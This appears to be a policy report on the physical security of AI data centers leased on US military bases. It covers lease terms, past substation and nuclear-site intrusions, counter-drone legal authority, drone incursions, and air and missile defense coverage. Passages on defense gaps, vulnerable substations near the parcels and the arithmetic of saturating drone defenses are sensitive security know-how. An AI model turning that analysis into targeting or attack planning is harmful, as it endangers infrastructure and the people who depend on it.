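The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the January notice for Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway, requires the project to be viable without any Army contribution, "monetary or otherwise," and bars bidders from negotiating the main lease terms. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reports that bidders also had to submit a plan for dealing with physical, cyber and supply-chain risks.

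The January notice does not mention guards. In June 2026, however, the U.S. Army offered land for power plants at seven other installations, and its *RFP for ENHANCED USE LEASE (“EUL”) OPPORTUNITY COMMERCIAL POWER GENERATION* (2026) makes the tenant responsible for "operating, securing, and maintaining" the project. A data center tenant would probably have the same duties, and so would need to hire its own guards and pay for its own inner fence.

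The Air Force advertises the "security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property" on its page for Edwards. Patrols on the surrounding land could discourage intruders, but this promotional phrase does not commit anyone to guard a tenant's building. The Air Force notice that opened the bidding in October 2025 requires a data center project to cost at least $500 million and sets out the rent and the base's claim on power, but it does not offer guards.

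Whether a leased parcel will be inside the controlled perimeter depends on the parcel. The Edwards land is inside it now, but the Air Force has promised to try to move the fence, which could leave a tenant outside. Where moving it is not feasible, the tenant's workers will have to meet the base's security requirements. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, on the website of Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, gives the same answer. Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that Arnold would receive no data center proposals in a round that closed on May 29, but gave no reason.

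Federal leases give the government some control. Doran, Morton and colleagues write in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) that Army leases include a right to inspect the property, which private ground leases usually limit more tightly. For Energy Department land, they describe leasing powers under the Atomic Energy Act and reviews of mission needs and environmental effects, but they do not mention a duty to protect the tenant.

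None of these solicitations, agency answers or accounts of lease terms contains a promise of military guards for a tenant's data center, and no such promise was found in any other public document. Military police would presumably respond to gunfire on a leased parcel as they would elsewhere on the base, but tenants have no published response time to plan around. The National Law Review also lists limits on government indemnification among the drawbacks of building on a base, so the government might not cover a tenant's losses if military police arrived late.

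Local police may not be a simple substitute, because some of the parcels in the Army's November request are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, where state and local authority is limited. On those parcels, the tenant and the base would need to agree in advance on who answers emergency calls, who makes arrests and who may use force. Escobar (2026), the member of Congress for El Paso, listed the security implications of the Fort Bliss data center among local concerns in a May 2026 letter to Army Secretary Driscoll.

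### The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. Its perimeter is far stronger than what a commercial data center is likely to have. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outside wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans, splashed human blood on the wall and struck it with hammers.

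The Energy Department's inspector general published the findings that August in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex*. Alarms sounded as the activists crossed the fences. But cameras that should have shown the area had been out of service for about six months, and frequent false alarms had made guards less likely to take each one seriously. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists did not immediately secure them, and he let them move around and take things out of their backpacks.

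The inspector general also blamed how the department had divided responsibility. One contractor supplied the guards and another maintained the cameras and sensors, so repairs that the guards badly needed sat in another company's backlog. For long periods, officials used extra patrols in place of broken equipment. Some federal staff at the site believed they couldn't step in because the department's policy was to leave contractors alone. A leased data center could easily have the same problem if the base is responsible for the outer fence, the tenant for the inner one, and a security company for the guards.

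The activists at Y-12 never entered the building, and its thick walls and armed guards might well have stopped them if they had tried. They made no attempt to hide once they reached it, so nobody knows how the guards would have handled a real assault. At a data center, however, three saboteurs with explosives and several unchallenged minutes beside the transformers or chillers outside the walls could stop work for weeks or longer.

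Federal trespass law does little to deter a determined intruder. A jury convicted the three activists of sabotage and damaging government property, and a judge sentenced them to prison terms of about three to five years. In 2015 an appeals court threw out the sabotage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the activists intended to interfere with national defense. Foreign agents who blew up a transformer would face much more serious charges, but the prospect of prison did not stop the activists, who had expected it.

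### Lines, pipes and substations outside the fence

A fence protects only what is inside it, and a data center's power, water and data lines mostly come from outside. Even a gas-fired power plant on the site would need a pipeline. The Air Force notes that a substation with 220- and 500-kilovolt connections stands immediately outside the fence at Edwards. Developers are drawn to the parcels because they are near such equipment, but an attacker could strike it without entering the base.

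TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* describes similar connections at the bases in the Army's November request. Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky has no water distribution network, and a single 69-kilovolt line crosses the land there. Lines at that voltage usually carry tens of megawatts, so a large campus would need its own power plant or a new connection. An eight-inch gas pipeline serves Tooele Army Depot in Utah. At Fort Bragg, Duke Energy supplies electricity, and a Piedmont Natural Gas pipeline runs next to the proposed development area.

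The best-known American attack on such equipment happened outside San Jose, California, on April 16, 2013. Shortly before 1 a.m., someone entered underground vaults near Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation and cut fiber-optic cables, which disrupted local telephone and emergency service. About half an hour later, one or more people fired more than 100 rifle rounds in 19 minutes from outside the substation's chain-link fence and disabled 17 transformers. Police arrived about a minute after the shooting stopped, found the gate locked and left.

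In the comparison of times described earlier, the barriers at Metcalf added no delay, because the attackers could shoot the transformers without cutting the fence or running to them. Guards would have had to be close enough to interrupt the shooting. The attackers escaped, and a decade later the authorities had charged nobody.

The damage cost about $15 million, and repairs took 27 days. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and asking customers to use less. The bullets mostly pierced the transformers' cooling equipment, which leaked about 52,000 gallons of oil, and the transformers shut down as they overheated. Workers could therefore repair most of them rather than replace them. Explosives against a transformer's internal windings could have destroyed it. A data center fed by one dedicated substation would also have fewer ways to reroute power than the California grid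 had.

On December 3, 2022, gunfire damaged two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, close to Fort Bragg. About 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, and Duke restored the last of them on December 7. Schools closed and the county imposed a curfew. The local grid had fewer alternative routes for power than San Jose's, so a smaller attack caused a much larger outage.

| | Metcalf, 2013 | Moore County, 2022 |
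|---|---|---|
| Targets | One large transmission substation and nearby fiber cables | Two local substations |
| Physical damage | 17 transformers disabled, about $15 million | Equipment at both substations |
| Outage | No major blackout | About 45,000 customers |
| Recovery | 27 days to repair the substation | About four days to restore all power |

Data center operators commonly keep one to three days of diesel on site, so even a center whose generators cover its whole load could need fuel deliveries during an outage like the one in Moore County.

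If an attack destroyed a large transformer, the damage would be much harder to repair. In mid-2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a newly ordered power transformer at 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, gave a range of 80 to 210 weeks for new orders of large transformers. A utility with a spare could replace a destroyed transformer in weeks, or it could move a unit from another site. The replacement would have to match the substation's voltage and design, and the largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons and need special transport.

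After Metcalf, federal regulators required grid owners to assess the physical security of certain substations and protect them. The rule, CIP-014, focuses on substations whose loss could destabilize a wider region or cause cascading blackouts. The Moore County substations were not important enough to the wider grid to be covered. A substation that mainly serves one data center might not be covered either, even if it feeds $40 billion of equipment. The data center's owner would then have to persuade or pay the utility to add walls, sensors and guards.

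A solid wall blocks a shooter's view of the transformers, and a second power line on a separate route means an attacker has to hit two places. Fiber cables can also enter the campus from different directions. Developers can take all these simple measures on private land too, and may find it easier there if they control the land where the substation stands.

### Whom the Army's backup power must serve

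An on-site power plant would let a data center keep working after an attack on the grid. The Army's November 2026 request appears to require something like this, because a plant must supply power within one hour of a grid outage and continue for at least 14 days. TechRadar reports these figures without saying who would receive the power. Since its article is about developers generating electricity for their own data centers, a reader could easily conclude that the Army requires two weeks of backup power for the data center.

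The Army's request requires the developer to provide contingency power to the base. Holland & Knight, citing individual sections of the request, describes this power as a mandatory part of the rent. The National Law Review also says the power is for the base, and adds that the developer must build whatever the base needs to receive it. The Army will not evaluate a proposal that fails this requirement. It prefers plants that can supply the base for up to 90 days, and the developer must test the arrangement at least once a year.

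Bidders must separately show how they will expand the power supply to meet the data center's full demand within five years of signing the lease. This requirement covers ordinary operation and does not guarantee the data center 14 days of power after an attack. The Army's June request for power plants also gave the base priority, but only during grid outages longer than four hours. ExecutiveGov reported that the power would sustain "mission-critical operations" at the host installations.

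A single power plant might supply both the base and the data center. Even a large Army base probably needs no more than about 100 or 150 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt plant would have plenty left for the data center, its main customer. The plant has to be able to run while disconnected from the grid (islanding) and to cut off some users so that others keep their power (load shedding). If an attack damaged part of the plant, the operator might have to cut off the data center to keep the base running.

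The Air Force's right of first refusal on a developer's power could have a similar effect. A company could build a power plant beside its data center and still have to give some of the electricity to the base when the grid failed. On private land, it could keep all the electricity unless an emergency order required otherwise. The company can protect itself on a base by paying for extra generating capacity.

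The one-hour limit would also be too long for a data center, because servers shut down within moments of losing power. The tenant would still need its own batteries and generators.

Fuel is a more serious constraint if an attacker damages the gas pipeline as well as the power lines. Generating 100 megawatts from diesel for 14 days would take roughly 2.4 million gallons, or about 270 tanker-truck loads. A one-gigawatt campus would need ten times as much. An owner could store enough diesel for the base and perhaps for the data center's cooling and controls, but probably not for two weeks of full-scale training. The Army also accepts nuclear reactors of up to 500 megawatts per unit, which can run for a year or more without new fuel. Until companies can build them at these sites, most large plants will depend on gas piped in under other people's land.

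## Counter-drone defense at US bases

An operator can launch a small drone from a parking lot miles away and fly it over a base's fence. To stop it, the base needs counter-drone defense, which means the sensors, jammers, nets, guns, lasers and interceptors used against small drones. This defense lowers p, the chance that an attack succeeds, only if the equipment works and someone at the site has legal authority to use it, and many American bases have lacked that authority.

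### Five steps to stopping a drone

Defenders have to detect a drone, track it, identify it, decide how to respond and then disable it. A failure at any step lets the drone through.

Radars, cameras, microphones and radio receivers can all detect drones, but they often pick up small ones only at close range, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases*. If a drone approaches at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), defenders who first detect it one kilometer away have 50 seconds for the other four steps. At three kilometers, they would have two and a half minutes.

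Tracking means following the drone continuously so that defenders can tell where it is going and aim at it. A large base needs many sensors, often from different manufacturers, and defenders have to combine the sensors' data. US Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending the American homeland, worked on this problem in September 2026 at Falcon Peak 26.2, the fourth in a series of exercises. Vincent (2026) reported in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that at least 20 companies took part and had to feed their sensor data into Lattice, a command program made by the defense company Anduril. The exercise also tested interceptor drones and shotgun-based weapons. Vincent gives no success rates, and this round focused on threats along the Mexican border, so the exercise is weak evidence of how a base would cope with a planned attack on a building.

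Identifying a drone's operator is difficult because a hobbyist and a spy may fly the same model of quadcopter. The Air Force's Air Mobility Command wants software that can sort drone operators into "careless, clueless, or criminal," Vincent (2026) reported in December in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*. Cory Siskind, whose company Base Operations is developing such software, told Vincent that officers on some recent deployments still logged sightings in spreadsheets. She has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of the current method. But if each base handles its sightings separately, a foreign agent who scouts several bases could look like a careless hobbyist at each one.

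The commander then has to decide whether the drone is a threat, whether the law allows a response and whether it would endanger bystanders. Some American bases are near cities and airports, where jamming might disrupt other radio equipment and a falling drone might hit someone. Molly Campbell, a drone expert at CNAS, told DefenseScoop that defending a base in the United States is therefore very different from defending one in the Middle East.

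The last step can be done with the widest range of equipment. Jammers interfere with the radio signals that control a drone, interceptors and guns destroy it, microwave weapons damage its electronics, and lasers burn through its body. No single method works against every drone, so Campbell recommends several overlapping systems that cover long and short distances.

Small failure rates add up over the sequence. If each of the five steps works 98% of the time, defenders stop only about 90% of the drones.

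### Section 130i and the 2025 guidance

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is normally a federal crime. Intercepting its control signals can also violate wiretap laws. In 2016, Congress enacted Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, which exempts the Defense Department from several such prohibitions. The department's personnel may track a drone, intercept its signals, warn its operator, jam it, take control of it, confiscate it or use reasonable force to destroy it.

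They may do so only to protect a covered facility. The Secretary of Defense must identify the facility through a risk assessment, after consulting the Secretary of Transportation about the airspace. The facility must also relate directly to a mission listed in the law. Until December 2025, the list had nine missions, which appear in an earlier edition of the U.S. Code. The table pairs them with bases that have offered land for data centers. The pairings are inferences from each base's publicly known work and do not show which bases the Pentagon has designated.

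| Mission in section 130i | Bases offering land that might fit |
|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence, including attack warning | Clear |
| Missile defense | Clear |
| National security space | Clear |
| Helping to protect the president and vice president | None obvious |
| Air defense of the United States | Elmendorf-Richardson |
| Combat support agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency | None obvious |
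| Special operations | Fort Bragg |
| Making, storing, moving or scrapping high-yield explosive munitions | Blue Grass, Tooele |
| Major test ranges and facilities | Dugway, Edwards, Arnold |

Congress added two more missions in the defense authorization act of December 18, 2025. One is helping officials respond to incidents involving nuclear, chemical or similar weapons. The other is much broader and matters more for data centers. According to the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, it covers the physical security of other property "owned, leased, or operated" by the Defense Department where the public lacks regular, unrestricted access. The defense secretary must determine that each such site is critical to the national defense and certify this to the Secretary of Transportation, the Attorney General and committees of Congress.

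Ten days before that act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on how to use section 130i. The Pentagon published it in late January 2026. Previously, commanders could act against a drone only inside the base's fence line. The Pentagon's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* says the guidance removes this limit and counts unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. Commanders can therefore respond to a drone that is only filming. The guidance also lets the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force designate covered facilities or delegate that task to their service chiefs.

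The Pentagon has not said publicly how far beyond a base's fence a commander may act. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’*, an Army spokesperson said commanders are expected to coordinate any action outside it. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said the commander of a newly designated base still has to write a defense plan and coordinate it with the Federal Aviation Administration, for example to keep jammers from interfering with nearby airports.

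### The inspector general's warning

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (January 20, 2026) found that the older arrangements had worked badly. It drew on visits to 10 installations where drones had intruded and interviews with officials from 35 organizations. It found more than 20 policy documents on counter-drone equipment, some of which contradicted one another. The Pentagon and the military services also kept separate lists of covered facilities that did not match.

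Once designated, a base still needed approval to operate its counter-drone equipment, but a 2020 policy required officials to buy and test the equipment before they applied. They had to spend money without knowing whether they could use what they bought. The inspector general found that a large percentage of installations had no approval.

Luke Air Force Base in Arizona trains 75% of the world's F-35 pilots, but it was not a covered facility. Officials there could not use counter-drone equipment to protect the training, according to DefenseScoop's report on the advisory. Since the Air Force had not covered its main F-35 training base, it probably would not have given priority to a leased data center.

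The advisory appeared after Hegseth signed the new guidance but describes the situation before it. It still lists nine missions, and a spokesman for the counter-drone task force said that some of its information was 18 months old. The new rules address several of the problems it describes, including confusion over who designates a facility, but they do not show how many bases have since obtained approval, equipment and trained operators. The Secretary of the Army agreed to the inspector general's recommendation for a single consolidated policy, but the inspector general's office was keeping it open until it received proof that the work was complete.

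### Whether a commercial data center would qualify

Neither section 130i nor the Pentagon's announcement of the new guidance mentions commercial data centers. A base commander's authority to protect one would be clearest if it sat well inside a base that the Pentagon had designated as a whole. If all of Dugway is covered, for instance, the commander can act against a drone near the data center because it is also over the proving ground. The law also protects people physically present at a covered facility, presumably including a tenant's technicians. But a designation can be as narrow as one building or asset. If it covers only an ammunition store, a data center several miles away might get little help from it.

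Elsewhere, a data center would probably need its own designation under the new property category. It could easily meet some of the conditions, because the military department still owns the land under an enhanced use lease, and the tenant would keep the public out even if the Air Force moved the base fence. The harder condition is that the site must be critical to the national defense. A campus running Top Secret military work could probably meet it. One that mainly trains commercial models would need the secretary to interpret that phrase broadly, perhaps by treating American leadership in AI as a defense interest. Driscoll's remark that the data centers are a critical resource for the Army does not replace a certification.

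The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* separately authorizes the Energy Department to defend those facilities and assets against drones. A commercial data center at Paducah or Savannah River would probably not count as a nuclear facility merely because it is on the department's land.

The equipment would also need operators with the authority to use it. The inspector general found that guards at a Navy office at the Newport News shipyard had no authority to use counter-drone systems, even where the site was covered, because they worked for a contractor. The December 2025 amendment removed this obstacle for contractors who have completed training and work under a Defense Department contract. A data center's guards might qualify this way, but a land lease alone would not be enough.

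Every installation, even one without a designation, keeps the right to defend itself and nearby military forces against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. Guards could presumably shoot at a drone dropping explosives, but it is less clear that they could jam one photographing a tenant's transformers.

The whole authority, including protection for designated sites, ends on December 31, 2030, within about two years of the planned start at Dugway and before the planned completion of Paducah. Congress has extended earlier deadlines three times since 2019, so another extension is likely.

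### What private operators and local police may do

A data center's owner has far less authority to stop drones than a base commander does. Private security teams may not jam or disable a drone, and it remains a federal crime for them to interfere with one in flight, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act*. The owner can watch for drones by lawful means, put nets or solid covers over exposed equipment, and call the police.

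Until recently, local police could not do much more. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the December 2025 defense act, lets trained state and local officers detect, track, disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat to critical infrastructure, public events and certain other sites. In July 2026 the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule that requires agencies to complete federal training and choose equipment from an approved list of specific models (McNabb, 2026, *Federal Agencies Move Quickly to Turn SAFER SKIES Act Into Operational Reality*). Agencies also need permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use jammers. The commission gave eligible agencies blanket permission for 180 days, which would run out around the start of 2027 unless the commission extends or replaces it.

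| Who is defending | May they jam or destroy a drone? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military at a covered facility | Yes | Approved plan and equipment, coordination with aviation officials |
| Military at any other base | Only in self-defense | Hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent |
| Certified local police | Yes, against a credible threat | Federal training, approved equipment, report to federal authorities within 48 hours |
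| Private data center operator | No | May observe lawfully, build barriers and call police |

State and local police powers to counter drones expire on December 31, 2031, according to *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, an alert from the American Association of Airport Executives. The Justice and Homeland Security departments also have counter-drone powers, which Congress widened in the same act. Federal agents could therefore protect a private campus against a specific threat, though they are unlikely to stay there all year.

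For a data center on private land, much depends on whether the local police department has a certified team on site when a drone is launched. At the speed used earlier, a drone launched a mile away would arrive in about 80 seconds, too soon for officers to come from elsewhere. A base with trained operators on duty has an advantage here. But a data center without a designation, on a parcel under exclusive federal jurisdiction, could be worse off than one in an industrial park, because it might have neither military protection beyond self-defense nor a police team free to act.

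### Recent incursions over bases

Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana is home to B-52 bombers and nuclear weapons storage. In March 2026 it had the first publicly reported drone incursions over an American bomber base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern*. The base confirmed to ABC News that it detected multiple unauthorized drones in its airspace during the week of March 9. Commanders ordered people to shelter in place and lifted the order later the same day. The base said it was investigating with federal and local law enforcement, and DroneXL (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in early April.

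Most of the more alarming details come from a confidential briefing document, dated March 15, that ABC News obtained. It describes several waves of 12 to 15 drones over sensitive areas, including the flight line. According to the document, the drones had long-range control links, used signals unlike those of commercial drones, and resisted jamming. Their flight paths might have helped the operators avoid being located, and the operators might have been testing the base's response, according to the same document. The base declined to comment on the number of drones.

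Nobody has publicly established who flew the drones. The flights took place while the United States was bombing Iran with aircraft that included B-52s, but no public evidence connects them to Iran, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*. If the description in the briefing is accurate, it fits a foreign service better than a hobbyist, but it does not identify the country.

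Northern Command had more success at another base at the end of February, little more than a week before the Barksdale flights began. In the first hours of the Iran campaign, its mobile counter-drone kit detected and defeated small drones over what General Gregory Guillot, the head of the command, called a strategic installation. The command later reported several incursions and said its personnel had used jamming. The kit, made by Anduril, also carries interceptor drones. Northern Command would not name the base or say whose drones they were, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to defeat.

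Guillot told senators on March 19 that about a quarter of the drones detected over military installations were being defeated, up from almost none a year earlier. The remaining drones were not all failures of defense, because some were probably harmless and some flew over bases that had no authority or equipment to stop them. The figure also excludes drones that nobody detected.

A Northern Command spokesperson told Breaking Defense that reported incursions rose from 230 in the year to September 2024 to about 420, or slightly more than one a day, over roughly the same period a year later. In December 2026, Siskind still cited Guillot's estimate of one or two a day and said he could not tell whether the problem was growing or more sensors were detecting it.

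Equipment remains scarce. Northern Command had only one mobile kit in March and expected more that spring. The Pentagon asked Congress for $20.6 billion for counter-drone defense in fiscal year 2027, more than five times the 2026 level, but Holland & Knight notes that most of the Pentagon's drone request would probably need separate legislation, and it is unclear whether that would pass. Guillot told the senators that he pays particular attention to strategic bases, such as those with bombers and submarines. A commercial tenant would have to compete with these bases for attention and equipment.

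These incursions could also weaken deterrence by punishment. Drone flights over bases have repeatedly gone without a public explanation, including a series over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in December 2023. A rival might conclude that q, its chance of being identified, is low if it launches drones near their targets. But an attack would leave wreckage and prompt a much larger investigation, so an attacker's chance of being identified is probably higher than these surveillance flights suggest.

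### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed that drones launched from nearby can destroy aircraft at military bases. Ukraine's security service hid more than 100 small drones in cargo trucks, had the trucks driven near air bases deep inside Russia, and launched the drones at parked aircraft on June 1, 2025. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials later estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those. Both numbers are large for a bomber force that Russia can no longer easily replace.

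One target was a base in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The distance gave it little protection because the drones flew only a short way from the trucks, and Russia's long-range air defenses had no chance to intercept them en route. Vogt and Kollars's argument that location inside the United States protects a data center therefore applies better to missiles than to small drones.

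The operation is weaker evidence of whether a rival would try this in peacetime. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, wanted credit for the attack and had little further retaliation to fear. It also spent about 18 months preparing, so C, the cost of the operation, was much higher than the price of the drones. A state that wanted to remain anonymous would have to get trucks, drones and helpers into position in the United States without being traced.

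The targets were also unusually easy to damage. A bomber parked in the open has a thin skin and may be full of fuel, so one small explosive charge in the right place can destroy it. Data centers spread their equipment over a much larger area, most of it under a roof. However, small drones have attacked critical fixed locations in the Middle East and Ukraine, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

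### How many drones get through

A defense that stops most drones can still let one through if enough of them come. If the defense stops each drone with probability k, and n drones attack, the chance of stopping all of them is k multiplied by itself n times, or kⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − kⁿ

The waves at Barksdale reportedly had 12 to 15 drones. If the chance of stopping each drone, k, is 0.9, the chance of stopping all 12 drones in a wave is 0.9¹², or about 28%, which leaves a 72% chance that at least one gets through. On average, 1.2 drones get through. The table gives the chance of at least one getting through for other illustrative values.

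| Drones in the attack | k = 0.9 | k = 0.95 | k = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 | 72% | 46% | 11% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

A defense facing 12 drones would need to stop each one about 99.1% of the time to have only a 10% chance of letting any through. Overlapping systems are the most plausible way to get close to that. Two systems that each stop 70% of drones would together stop 91%, if the second is just as effective against drones that got past the first. If both depend on the same radar, neither will stop a drone that the radar misses.

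The formula also treats each drone's interception as independent of the others. But drones in one attack are often the same model and arrive together. Suppose a jammer has a 90% chance of working against every drone of that model and a 10% chance of working against none. The average number getting through is still 1.2, but the chance that at least one gets through falls to 10%, and in that case all 12 do.

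A large enough attack can also overwhelm a defense. A system that can engage only eight drones in the time available will let at least four of the 12 through, however accurate it is. In that case k falls as n rises, and the formula understates the danger. In 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the threat that swarms (groups of drones that attack together) pose to military installations and how well existing defenses work against them.

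The chance that one drone gets through still differs from p, because one drone may not achieve what the attacker wants. A small drone usually carries at most a few kilograms of explosives. It might tear a hole in a roof or wreck one of many cooling units while the rest of the campus kept running. A campus with spare cooling capacity and more than one power connection could lose a single piece of equipment without stopping a training run for long. A hit that started a large fire or destroyed a transformer the whole site depended on would be much worse.

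Suppose an attacker sends 12 drones at a campus, the defense stops each one with probability k = 0.9, and every drone that gets through scores a hit. The attacker then has a 2.6% chance of stopping the campus for weeks if that takes four hits, and a 34% chance if it takes two. Spare equipment and walls between transformers complement jammers by raising the number of hits the attacker needs.

The attacker can respond by sending more drones. With 24 instead of 12, the chance of at least four hits rises from 2.6% to 21%.

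## Air and missile defense, and dispersal as an alternative

Jammers and small interceptors do little against larger weapons. Iran's Shahed-136, the best-known long-range attack drone, can fly more than 1,000 kilometers and carries roughly 50 kilograms of explosive, compared with a few kilograms for most small drones. It can follow a programmed route without a radio link, so jamming may not stop it. Cruise missiles fly like small pilotless jets, while ballistic missiles climb on a rocket and then fall toward the target. Both can carry several hundred kilograms and arrive much faster than the Shahed. Only air and missile defense can stop these missiles, and a data center's owner can't simply buy it.

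### What one battery protects

| Threat | Typical speed | Main defenses | Rough reach of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range attack drone | 185 km/h | Guns, interceptor drones, short-range missiles, fighters | A few kilometers for guns, tens for missiles |
| Cruise missile | 850 km/h | NASAMS, Patriot, fighters | Tens of kilometers if the missile flies low |
| Short- or medium-range ballistic missile | Several times the speed of sound | Patriot, THAAD | About 20 km for Patriot, 100 km or more for THAAD |
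| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About 7 km per second | Ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California | The whole country, against a few missiles |

A battery is a unit with its own radar, launchers and crew. NASAMS is a medium-range system that fires missiles also used by fighter jets. Patriot is the US Army's main air defense system, and THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Each system's range depends heavily on the target and the terrain.

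A Patriot battery guarding Fort Bliss's airfield from ballistic missiles might not protect a data center elsewhere on the base. Fort Bliss covers more than a million acres, while a circle with a radius of 20 kilometers covers about 310,000. Most Patriot radars also cover only about a third of the horizon at a time.

Low-flying weapons add another difficulty because the curve of the earth hides them. For a radar at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers at which the radar can see the target is about

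4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar on a 10-meter mast can detect a target flying at 50 meters from no more than 42 kilometers away, even over flat ground. A cruise missile covers that distance in about three minutes and a Shahed in about 14. A radar aircraft at 9,000 meters could detect the same cruise missile from more than 400 kilometers away, about half an hour before it arrived. That is enough time to launch fighters and alert a crew on the ground. But fighters may not stop every missile, so a site also needs interceptors nearby.

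### Which American bases have air defenses

The Washington area is the only part of the continental United States with well-known, permanent ground-based defenses against aircraft and cruise missiles. National Guard crews operate NASAMS batteries there. To stop intercontinental missiles, the military keeps 40 interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg in California. These are meant to protect the whole country from a small attack, such as one from North Korea, so every proposed data center site already benefits from them. They cannot stop cruise missiles or drones.

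None of the sites offered for data centers is publicly known to have permanent interceptors. Clear, in Alaska, has a powerful radar that only tracks missiles. The Air Force keeps armed fighters on alert at Elmendorf-Richardson to intercept aircraft. The Army air defense brigades based at Fort Bliss, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg train there and deploy to protect forces elsewhere, often overseas, rather than guarding their home bases with Patriot batteries.

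Some private data centers may have better air defense coverage than the bases in the leasing programs. Three northern Virginia counties have more than 300 data centers, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). Those counties are next to Washington, so some of the data centers are probably closer to a working air defense battery than any of the bases are.

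### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile shield in January 2025, and his administration later named it Golden Dome. The plan combines existing radars and interceptors with new satellites, some of which would carry interceptors to hit missiles soon after launch. That May, Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. Congress approved about $24 billion for it that summer.

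Golden Dome's schedule depends on money that Congress had not provided by mid-2026. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for the system in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service. It wanted $17.12 billion of that through budget reconciliation, a procedure that requires a separate law. The defense bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 included less than $400 million for the system. Democrats on the committee complained that they had no detailed plan and questioned whether the system could be built at all.

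In his order, Trump called for defending citizens and "critical infrastructure" against any foreign aerial attack and told the Pentagon to draw up a prioritized list of places to defend. The order doesn't mention data centers. A large AI campus could count as critical infrastructure, but so could thousands of power plants, ports and refineries. Balents wrote in August 2026 that extending Golden Dome's resilience approach to AI data centers was a logical step that the Pentagon had not taken.

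Even a working Golden Dome might do little to deter limited attacks. American satellites would detect a ballistic missile launch almost at once, so the threat of retaliation already makes such an attack unattractive. A limited attack with long-range drones is more plausible, because an attacker could launch them from a cargo ship offshore and the ship's owner might not reveal who was responsible. Defense against drones depends more on low-altitude radar and cheap interceptors near the target than on satellites.

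### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. At about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time the next day, objects struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Emergency services cut the site's power and shut off its backup generators while they put out the fire, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report*. The site therefore could not run on backup power, as it could have in a grid failure.

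The data center belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. AWS soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

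The UAE's air defenses, which include American-made Patriot and THAAD batteries, were active, and by mid-March the country's forces had intercepted more than 1,500 drones and nearly 300 missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Dubai says building hit by debris from intercepted attack*. It is not publicly known whether a battery covered the Amazon buildings or how many drones flew at them. Even a defense that stopped 95% of 1,500 drones would let 75 through. Amazon's own guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

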